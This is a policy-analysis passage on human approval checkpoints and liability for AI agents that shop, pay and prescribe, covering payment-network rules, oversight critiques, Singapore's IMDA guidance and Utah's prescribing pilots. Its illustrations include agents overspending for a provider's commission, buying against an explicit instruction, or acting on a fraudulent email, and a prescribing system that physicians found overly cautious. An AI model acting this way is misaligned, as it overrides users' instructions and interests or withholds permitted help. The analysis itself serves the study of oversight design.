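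The family's $2,800 maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which does not normally go to the merchant. This helps the family bargain, because they need not reveal their limit to the airline's agent.

### What the card networks now require

No merchant has to adopt AP2, but a company that wants its agents to pay by card must deal with the card networks. Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Under the framework, according to Goodwin, a provider (the platform through which users place orders by agent) must register with the network, then verify and authenticate the user's instruction. It must also enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated and keep records, including the details of each transaction.

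Visa accepts advance authorisation, but only with evidence that a particular user gave it. In a European programme called Agentic Ready, Visa linked each transaction to a verified user and an explicit instruction, and secured every transaction with passkeys.

Mastercard's arrangements are similar, though its published material gives less detail about the provider's duties. Its Agent Pay programme requires agents to register with the network, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, and only verified agents can start a transaction. Mastercard also gives merchants "purchase intent data", which includes the basket, the spending limits and how long the permission lasts.

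In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, an open standard designed to work with AP2. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in one record, which Mastercard expects all sides to use in a dispute. Mastercard said it would build the standard into Agent Pay over the following months. In June it announced a version for payments between machines, which includes spending limits that software enforces (Mastercard, 2026).

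Goodwin thinks the networks' rules and guidance are partly meant to "slow down" adoption and make users define what they are delegating. It also warns that a provider that follows the rules and guidance may avoid network penalties but can still face a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

The records also have to reach whoever decides the dispute. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, so a panel at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could check what shoppers had delegated (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026).

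### What a signature cannot prove

Wagman wants advance authorisation, but she also states the main objection to how companies are building it. In her words, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

Suppose the family's agent finds two flights that meet every limit, one at $2,300 and the other at $2,750. It picks the more expensive one because the airline pays the agent's provider a commission. The signatures are valid and every check passes. AP2's security guidance accepts that a manipulated agent may choose badly, and relies on the limits to contain the damage. The limits would prevent a $20,000 loss, but they don't stop the agent from spending $450 more than it needed to.

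The agent can also misinterpret the user's instructions before she signs, because it drafts the limits. She can correct the draft on the trusted surface, but only if she notices what is missing. Some instructions never reach the payment system. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop and the payment service have records of a valid order and a valid charge, but only the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy.

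The signature may be weak evidence that the user agreed. AP2 allows the mandate to be signed either with the user's own digital credential or by the company that provides the agent, which obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second method is simpler to build and may satisfy a merchant, but in a dispute between the user and that company, the signature is only the company's own statement that the user agreed. AP2 does not cover how to resolve disputes or how long to keep the evidence.

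### Four replies, and how far each has got

Supporters' first answer is to put more into the mandate. Wagman wants it to record the user's priorities and the trade-offs the user would accept or reject, in a form that the merchant's agent, the payment provider and any later arbiter could verify. As of December 2026, AP2 has working fields for money, sellers, items and payment dates, and a method for adding others, but a standard way of recording priorities is still a proposal.

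This approach probably works only up to a point, because AP2's checks run in ordinary code and each limit needs an exact test. Code can test "within 500 metres of the beach", but the agent will have to use judgement about "somewhere the children will like", however long the mandate grows. Luitel suggests keeping the user's original request next to the structured limits, which would at least let someone compare the two afterwards. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. Fortune notes that the bill does not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the shop and the payment service, which is the link missing in the shirt example.

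Another answer is to have the agent check with the user in defined circumstances. Merchants using AP2 can already demand confirmation, and card issuers can make the user verify a payment. Goodwin recommends a pause for unusual merchants or amounts and for new payment systems. Version 0.2 still has no standard field for a personal condition like the family's. Anyone who adds such conditions also concedes part of the argument to defenders of checkpoints, because some purchases will again wait for a person.

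Neither of these measures deals with the commission on the $2,750 flight. To address it, Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty, modelled on the rules that require brokers and financial advisers to disclose conflicts and act in their clients' best interests. Enforceable standards would govern whose interests a consumer agent serves and how its provider discloses paid influence, and independent checks would confirm whether the agent followed the mandate.

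OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but the retired Instant Checkout shows how a conflict of interest can arise. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect search rankings, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Yet when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. It may have had a good practical reason, since Instant Checkout made buying easier. But a user had no way to tell whether that was the reason, and a signed mandate would not have helped her.

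The last reply accepts that agents will sometimes choose badly and tries to settle beforehand who pays. Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. On that test, the airline might pay for the bags its agent quietly removed, and the AI company might pay for a misread date. She adds that companies could price and insure the risk once they knew who carried it. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules covering developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks, and thinks new legislation may be unnecessary. Its members are banks, which expect customers to come to them for compensation when an agent makes a mistake. Existing payment law and card rules cover some of these losses, but rules written specifically for losses caused by agents are still proposals.

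Wagman doubts that private standards can allocate losses, because each party would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. But her own best precedent suggests that they can. When the US card industry moved to chip cards in 2015, the networks used their own rules to make whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses. They could do so because banks and merchants needed access to the networks. AI companies were outside that system until recently, but Visa's registration requirement brings them into it, and a network that can make a provider register could also make it accept a share of the losses.

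## The case that approval is often empty and moves blame to the approver

Card networks could make AI companies bear more of the losses their agents cause, but a record of human approval tends to shift losses to the person who approved. Wagman objects to approvals mainly because they defeat the purpose of having an agent. Other critics argue that the person approving often cannot provide the check that people assume approval provides, but still takes the blame.

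Most of these critics write about pilots, drivers and officials who work with automated systems, not people who shop through an agent, so their arguments don't all apply equally well to an approval checkpoint.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control. The person then protects the technology's reputation, the reverse of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

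One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had also known for weeks about the pipe that clogged that night and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

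Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the blame fell only on them and not on the people who designed the control room or ran the plant.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a case with more serious consequences for the person blamed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved unreliable, so the captain ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The helmsmen then lost track of which station was steering, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

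Elish's evidence has limits, some of which she states. She studied how the press and official reports assign blame, not how courts assign liability, and she picked accidents that illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how common the problem is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the story became public.

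A person supervising an automated system can be partly at fault and still take some of the blame that belongs to someone else. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, who had apparently been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber settled with the victim's family and never faced criminal charges.

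The Uber driver had to notice a problem while the car kept driving itself, then take over within seconds. An agent at a checkpoint waits for an answer, so the main danger in Elish's cases, a sudden emergency after hours of passive watching, is much smaller. But a checkpoint creates a record of a named person approving one specific action, which a test drive does not. Elish's closest example is a 2015 Tesla proposal in which the car would change lanes by itself only after the driver approved the move by clicking the turn signal. The click would have permitted the lane change and also made it look like the driver's own decision.

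The bookkeeper who approved £8,000 for a fraudster could be in the same position. Suppose the agent had changed the supplier's bank details that morning because of a fake email, and her screen showed the supplier's name and the amount but not the change. She would have had no reason to refuse. Whoever let the agent edit bank details and whoever designed the screen could have prevented the loss, but the log would contain only her name.

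### When a promise of review protects a bad system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2021, final version 2022) surveys 41 policies on such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, others stress that officials may depart from the computer's advice, and a few require "meaningful" human involvement, a term the law has since tried to define.

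Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight. First, people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. He supports this with experiments on how people defer to automated advice or override it for bad reasons. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. Promising that an official will check each result reassures the public without fixing anything, and it lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

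Green has made a similar point about private companies. He told the Financial Times that the people who oversee automated bans on Gmail accounts have many cases to review and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Michigan's use of MIDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud, provides evidence on both sides. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Cases were not randomly assigned to human review, so review may not explain the whole difference. Even if it does, a system that is wrong in 44% of the fraud findings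 a person has reviewed is still indefensible. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination, a kind of remedy Green distrusts.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

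A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers has no public to consult, but before relying on its reviewers, it could still test whether they catch errors. The drawback is that gathering evidence takes time, and meanwhile an agency may keep using a bad manual process instead of an imperfect but better automated one.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and two fellow US law professors disagree with one another about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no side on whether a person should be involved. They criticize lawmakers for adding a person without deciding why. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists suggest that combining a person with a machine will give the strengths of both, but the result can just as easily be a slow system in which the person rarely disagrees with the machine.

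They identify nine roles that a person might fill. The examples below apply them to AI agents.

| Role | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A manager notices that the flight is on the wrong weekend |
| Resilience | An accounts clerk shuts the agent down when it starts paying invoices twice |
| Justificatory | A letting officer explains to an applicant why the company refused her |
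| Dignitary | A person considers a job application, because rejection by software alone would be demeaning |
| Accountability | A named director answers for the payment |
| Stand-in | A company adds an approval step to show that it has done something about AI risk |
| Friction | Waiting for approval stops an agent from placing 500 orders in a minute |
| "Warm body" | An approval step preserves someone's job |
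| Interface | A shop assistant passes a customer's request to the agent and explains the result |

These roles need different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a refusal must understand how the system reached it, but need not be able to reverse it. A person who absorbs blame only has to be present. If a law requires only "human involvement", a company can comply in the cheapest way, and nobody can tell whether the requirement has worked. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the role, or to make the companies that build and use these systems state it, though they expect few companies to admit that they want someone to blame.

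People also disguise one role of the human approver as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs will usually say that its members catch errors. Sometimes they do, but lawmakers who accept the argument without testing it may overlook a better remedy, such as requiring more accurate software.

The list leaves out two purposes that defenders see in approval, showing intent and giving consent, probably because it deals mostly with decisions that institutions make about other people. A shopper who approves her own order, by contrast, is agreeing to a purchase. Even a careless tap can bind her, so the critics' complaint about blame is more serious in her case.

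Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation. US rail rules already do this for some train control systems. Designers must allow for operators' limited memory and attention, and the system must warn operators in time to act and tell them what the automation has done and why. After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators began requiring certain applicants to submit control room designs based on research into how people use equipment. Such rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues concede that they may be harder to justify where a mistake cannot injure anyone. Regulators are unlikely to write such detailed rules for the screen where a user approves an agent's coffee order.

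### Judging whoever put the system to use

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article for the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's online Digest, looks at what happens when someone sues. US courts often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A person is careless if she skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

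B < P × L

Suppose one in 100 changes to a supplier's bank details is fraudulent and the payment is £8,000. The expected loss is £80, so it would be careless to skip a £5 phone call to the supplier. If the details have not changed and the risk is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 8p and the call is not worth making.

Htin argues that the formula fails when nobody can carry out the precaution. A hospital might buy software because it finds tumours in patterns no doctor can see, and then ask a doctor to verify the results. The burden of verifying them is practically infinite. Htin concludes that a regulator who requires such a check is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

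However, an infinite burden should clear the doctor under Hand's formula, since nobody is negligent for failing to do the impossible. The doctor risks liability only if a court abandons the formula and infers negligence from the harm. Htin warns that courts do this, but cites no negligence judgment as an example. Besides, most checkpoints for AI agents require something that can be done. The bookkeeper could have phoned the supplier if the screen had shown the change and she had had the time. She lacked information that her employer could have provided cheaply.

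That supports Htin's main proposal, to move the duty of care. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-stakes system without designing the work around human limits. It might have to show that person when the model is dealing with unfamiliar data, for example, or train staff on how the system fails. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system and report failures. The developer's defence is the weak point, because following a standard could become as empty as the approvals it was meant to replace if it mostly means keeping the right documents.

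Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). Liability often depends on intent, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If the law kept requiring intent, companies could escape liability by using software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people and organisations behind the software by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without proof of fault). In their view, a company should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

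On this approach, the bookkeeper's approval would not settle whether her employer had been careful. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the agent change bank details and to hide the change from her. But Ayres and Balkin developed the approach mainly for defamation and copyright. They also count users among the people behind the software, so a shopper who gave reckless instructions could fall below the standard too. Reasonable care may also require human approval before large payments, as one of the deployer's precautions.

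### Three separate claims

These critics claim that reviewers miss errors, that approval puts blame on the wrong person, and that approval makes bad systems acceptable. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true when the other two are false. In the summary of his paper, Green presents the third as a result of failed oversight, though he also argues that it would still hold if oversight worked.

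Reviewers might miss most errors without any further harm. For example, a company's clerk might catch almost none of an agent's mistakes, but the company bears every loss itself and bought the agent because tests showed fewer mistakes than under the old process. The clerk's approvals waste her time, but nobody blames her for the mistakes, and nobody relied on her review when choosing the agent.

Even a good reviewer can be blamed. Suppose she stops 95 of 100 bad payments, and her employer sacks her for approving one of the other five, although the screen didn't show that the account had changed. Even so, the agent may be well worth using. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, even though pilots take too much of the blame when it fails.

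Finally, the promise of human review can help a bad system win acceptance, even when the reviewers are excellent and blame is assigned fairly. A benefits agency might score claimants for fraud according to where they live, while its officials correct every factual mistake and its head takes public responsibility. The promise of review may still have silenced people who objected to judging claimants by their neighbourhood, and checking individual files does not address that objection.

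These problems need different remedies. A company can redesign or drop a check that catches nothing. Correcting misplaced blame means changing contracts, disciplinary rules or liability law. Only a requirement like Green's, that a system be justified before it is adopted, deals with systems that nobody should have adopted.

### How defenders answer, and what would settle it

Defenders of checkpoints can accept nearly all of the critics' examples and blame the design. The Three Mile Island operators lacked a gauge, and the bookkeeper lacked a line of text. Their position differs from that of a reviewer who has enough time, the relevant facts, some knowledge of the subject and real power to refuse. Crootof and colleagues agree that someone with "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision might legitimately be held responsible for it. Artzt and deVadoss set much the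 same conditions.

This defence answers much of the complaint about blame. It is less convincing about missed errors, because good review takes a lot of the labour that companies buy agents to save. Reviewing 200 payments for three minutes each takes ten hours. A deployer could give that much attention to a few payments a day, so the defence works best for a small number of checkpoints. It does little to answer the complaint about legitimation, since a better reviewer makes an unjust system look more respectable.

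Green concedes that whether better-designed oversight would work is an open empirical question. A company could test it by planting bad payments among the real ones, with a later check to block any that reviewers approve. It would randomly assign the agent's proposals to the ordinary approval screen or to a better one, with more information and fewer cases per reviewer. It would then compare the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop or correct) and the number of good payments they wrongly refuse. If the better screen still worked well after six months, the defenders would be right that bad design was the problem. The critics would be right to doubt human approval itself if the catch rate stayed low despite ample time and information. US rail rules set a useful precedent by asking companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that they can later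 compare them with experience.

Catch rates don't measure blame. To study it, researchers would need records of who paid or lost a job after approved actions went wrong, and of what the approver could have seen at the time. They could also give people two accounts of the same loss, identical except that in one an employee tapped Approve, and ask how much they blame her. If people blamed her more when she had tapped Approve, even though the screen had hidden the problem, that would support Elish's argument.

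A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, provides a little evidence on legitimation. It found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, so a human presence may make a decision more acceptable whether or not the person improves it. But the source of the data affected people's views far more than who or what made the decision. The study also measured opinions of decisions, while Green's claim is about which systems agencies adopt. A closer test would be to offer procurement officials the same flawed system, with and without a promise of human review, and compare how many would buy it in each case.

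## The case for stopping only at some actions, and how to choose them

If a clerk has time to check only 20 of the 200 payments an agent proposes, someone has to decide which 20 she checks.

The middle view is that an agent should need approval only when a mistake would be serious or irreversible, or when there is some reason to doubt the agent. The agent completes everything else within limits, and a person may check a sample later. People on both sides of the argument come close to this position. Wagman, who wants to stop requiring approval for every purchase, would still let a user make the agent ask before buying a non-refundable fare. Artzt and deVadoss would require human review at clear thresholds, but they say much less about where to set them.

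### Singapore's four kinds of checkpoint

Singapore has official guidance on this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations that deploy agents. A minister launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale", and suggests requiring approval in four kinds of case:

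- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median
- cases that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above an amount they set

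The entry on irreversible actions, read literally, would again require approval for nearly everything, because it covers every email and payment. IMDA can't intend that, since it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount. A more useful test is how difficult or expensive a mistake would be to correct. A shop will refund a box of coffee filters after payment, but an email accepting a supplier's offer may bind the company for a year.

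The entry on unusual behaviour, unlike the others, doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous actions beforehand. Travel agents routinely buy connecting flights, so a list of risky actions probably wouldn't include the connection that gave Goodwin's traveller one hour to clear customs. Software could flag it by comparing it with the usual connection on that route. It would also raise false alarms, since unusual choices are often good.

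IMDA also advises keeping the approval request short and clear about the risk, perhaps with a confidence score, and leaving out long logs. A yes or no is enough for something like access to a database. For a complex plan, letting the reviewer edit it may work better. For a high-risk action, a deployer can require the reviewer to give written reasons before approving or rejecting it.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, is one of IMDA's examples. It needs no approval to read a file. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can last permanently for that command or project. In both cases, the developer is authorising later actions in advance. To limit the danger, CodeBuddy asks for approval again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for example because someone has added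 an instruction to write an unexpected file.

To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how quickly they respond. Few rejections or very fast answers may mean that reviewers have stopped checking. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer rejects one proposal in 100, and every rejection is justified. She has caught every error if the agent is wrong 1% of the time, but only 5% of the errors if it is wrong 20% of the time. The override rate is the same in both cases, so the deployer also needs an independent estimate of the agent's error rate, from a later audit or from planted mistakes. A short review time doesn't necessarily show carelessness either, since three seconds may be enough to check a routine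 order of printer paper. A reviewer who knows that her manager is watching her override rate can also raise it by rejecting a few good proposals.

### Sorting a help desk's tickets

IMDA's clearest example of choosing between actions comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

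| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | The user who raised the ticket confirms the agent's proposal; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Account-code updates, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; a qualified engineer must approve it |
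| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releasing software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work; the agent does not touch it |

This account comes from Dayos, which has a product to sell. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates for any tier, so the case illustrates a method without showing that it worked.

Some of the sorting looks doubtful. Password resets are in tier 1, where the person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal. This catches misunderstandings but gives no protection against fraud. A reset is easy to reverse if the agent picks the wrong account by accident, but the harm is much harder to undo if an impostor requested it and has already read the account holder's email. In 2023 intruders reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing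 as an employee. Access requests are also in tier 1, while changes to permissions are in tier 3, and the boundary between them is not obvious.

Tier 3 is a sensible addition to the usual choice between asking for approval and not asking. If the possible loss is very large and a reviewer would miss many of the errors, neither option may be good enough, and the company should not give the agent the task.

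Another company in the framework, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, grades whole agents on five levels of agency. Limited agents get a light review before launch, while powerful ones get extra testing and technical controls. This is easier to administer than sorting single actions, but a low-risk agent can still occasionally take a high-risk action.

X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and the final choice of candidate. But a recruiter who approves a shortlist may pay little attention to the applicants the agent ranked near the bottom. Checkpoints generally have this weakness, because they show the reviewer the agent's proposed action and she has to look elsewhere for what it left out.

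### A rule for when to ask

Tiers are a rough way of weighing the benefits of asking against the drawbacks. In a 1999 paper, "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces", Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed how to make that comparison explicitly. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then compared the expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) of doing nothing, asking first, and opening the calendar without asking. Broadly, LookOut left the user alone when the probability was low, asked when it was in between, and acted when it was high.

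A simple version for checkpoints is to ask when

p × d × L + V > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, V is the legal value of having a recorded approval, and c is the burden of asking. If V is zero and the reviewer catches every error, this is Learned Hand's test for negligence, with asking as the precaution. The catch rate d matters because a precaution that fails 95% of the time is worth a twentieth of one that always works.

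The table takes V as zero and c as $1, roughly two minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour.

| Action | p | d | L | p × d × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable booking | 2% | 0.5 | $800 | $8.00 | Yes |
| Small order | 2% | 0.5 | $15 | $0.15 | No |
| The same booking, with a reviewer who barely looks | 2% | 0.05 | $800 | $0.80 | No |
| $800 booking with a $20 cancellation fee | 2% | 0.5 | $20 | $0.20 | No |
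| Small order from an unfamiliar seller | 20% | 0.5 | $15 | $1.50 | Yes |

With a 2% error rate and a reviewer who catches half the errors, asking for approval is worthwhile once the potential loss exceeds $100. The loss is often much smaller than the price, as with the refundable booking, so whether the user can get the money back is a better test than the amount spent. The last row supports IMDA's checkpoint for unusual behaviour, because doubt about an action can justify asking even when little money is involved.

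Requiring approval for the $800 booking stops being worthwhile if reviewers catch fewer than 6.25% of errors. A deployer whose reviewers catch fewer than that should redesign the checkpoint or drop it. Experiments on how many errors people catch are therefore as relevant to this choice as the price of the booking.

Nobody knows p exactly, and an agent's own confidence score may be wrong, but a better estimate matters mainly when the benefit of asking is close to its cost. Asking about the $800 booking is worthwhile unless the agent's error rate is below 0.25%. When the possible loss is very large, asking can be worthwhile even if an error is very unlikely. If deleting the wrong customer database would cost $2 million and the chance that the agent has picked the wrong one is one in 100,000, a reviewer who catches half of such errors saves an average of $10 per request.

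A user can lose much more than two minutes when an agent asks for approval. Suppose the user from Wagman's argument wants two concert tickets for $1,000, would have paid $1,200, and has a 10% chance of losing them if the agent waits for her. Waiting costs her $20 on average, on top of the interruption. With the same 2% error rate and 50% catch rate, the check would save her at most $10, so she is better off authorising the purchase in advance.

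The legal value, V, depends on whose interests one counts. A record of approval may settle a dispute quickly, which helps everyone. But V can be negative for the user if her approval moves the loss to her. Suppose that after a mistake with an $800 booking, she would get back half her money on average if she hadn't approved it, and nothing if she had. Without a checkpoint, her expected loss is 2% of $400, or $8. With a checkpoint that catches half the errors, it is 1% of $800, also $8. For her, V is therefore minus $8. The checkpoint halves the number of mistakes but leaves her expected loss unchanged, and it takes a dollar's worth of her time. The company that would have refunded her saves $8 per booking.

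If she catches only 5% of the errors, her expected loss rises to $15.20, and the company still saves $8. A company that designs its own approval screen can therefore gain from asking for approval even when users rarely notice mistakes. The refund figures are invented, and the real division of losses depends on the payment method and the country, but the incentive exists wherever approval weakens a user's claim.

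The rule also accounts poorly for harm that people don't measure in money. A letting company using it might correctly calculate that refusing a tenant costs the company almost nothing, but that calculation leaves out the harm to the person who needs somewhere to live.

### When reviewers run out of time

The $1 in these examples is right only if the reviewer always has another two minutes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company where that stopped being true. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study used records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

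By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still received approval without a comment. AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of careful attention. If so, each extra approval request makes them less likely to catch problems in the others, and a checkpoint that seems to cost $1 by itself may cost much more when many requests are waiting.

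A deployer with limited review time should therefore rank actions by how much loss each minute of checking prevents. A three-minute check that saves $8 ranks above a 20-minute check that saves $30. The reviewer works down the list until her time runs out. For the remaining actions, the deployer has to rely on limits and audits or keep the agent off the task.

Critics of checkpoints can also draw on this study, because the decline in human review did no visible damage. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had achieved little. But counting reversals can miss security holes and code that will be expensive to maintain later. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They studied one company, and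 a bad software change can usually be reversed, unlike a payment to a fraudster.

The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers. He and his colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, so that the choice doesn't depend on the size of the backlog.

### Utah's temporary checkpoint

A deployer that has just switched on an agent doesn't know the agent's error rate, so it can't use the rule with much confidence. Utah has dealt with this by requiring approval at first and reducing the requirement as evidence accumulates.

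On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
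2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a person.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The system handles only topical treatments and passes anything else to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

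The first stage protects 100 patients and also measures how often the system is wrong. The decision rule leaves out this second benefit. A checkpoint can be worth running for a month even if no single approval is worth requiring on its own, because the results help the deployer choose where to require approval over the next year.

One hundred patients is a small sample, though. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, which doctors have prescribed for decades and which a patient can stop using, but the same result would be poor evidence of safety for a drug that can cause sudden harm. The agreement figure is also weak because a physician who sees the system's prescription first may simply go along with it. In a stricter test, she would write her own prescription before seeing the system's.

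An earlier Utah pilot shows that whether an AI system meets an accuracy target can depend on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians who checked its first five months agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would meet a 95% target like Nolla's only by the second measure. The system also declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of the clinical escalations among them were overly cautious. Doctronic's own physicians produced these figures, and the state has started an independent review.

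Utah requires more evidence in a third pilot, with Legion, whose system also renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and the system must reach more than 98% agreement. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. State officials answered that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and they later set up a joint working group with the board. Board members then helped develop the acne pilot.

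Utah has also dealt with part of the problem of a negative V. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract with Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. A patient therefore does not give up her claim by accepting the app's terms, whichever stage she is in.

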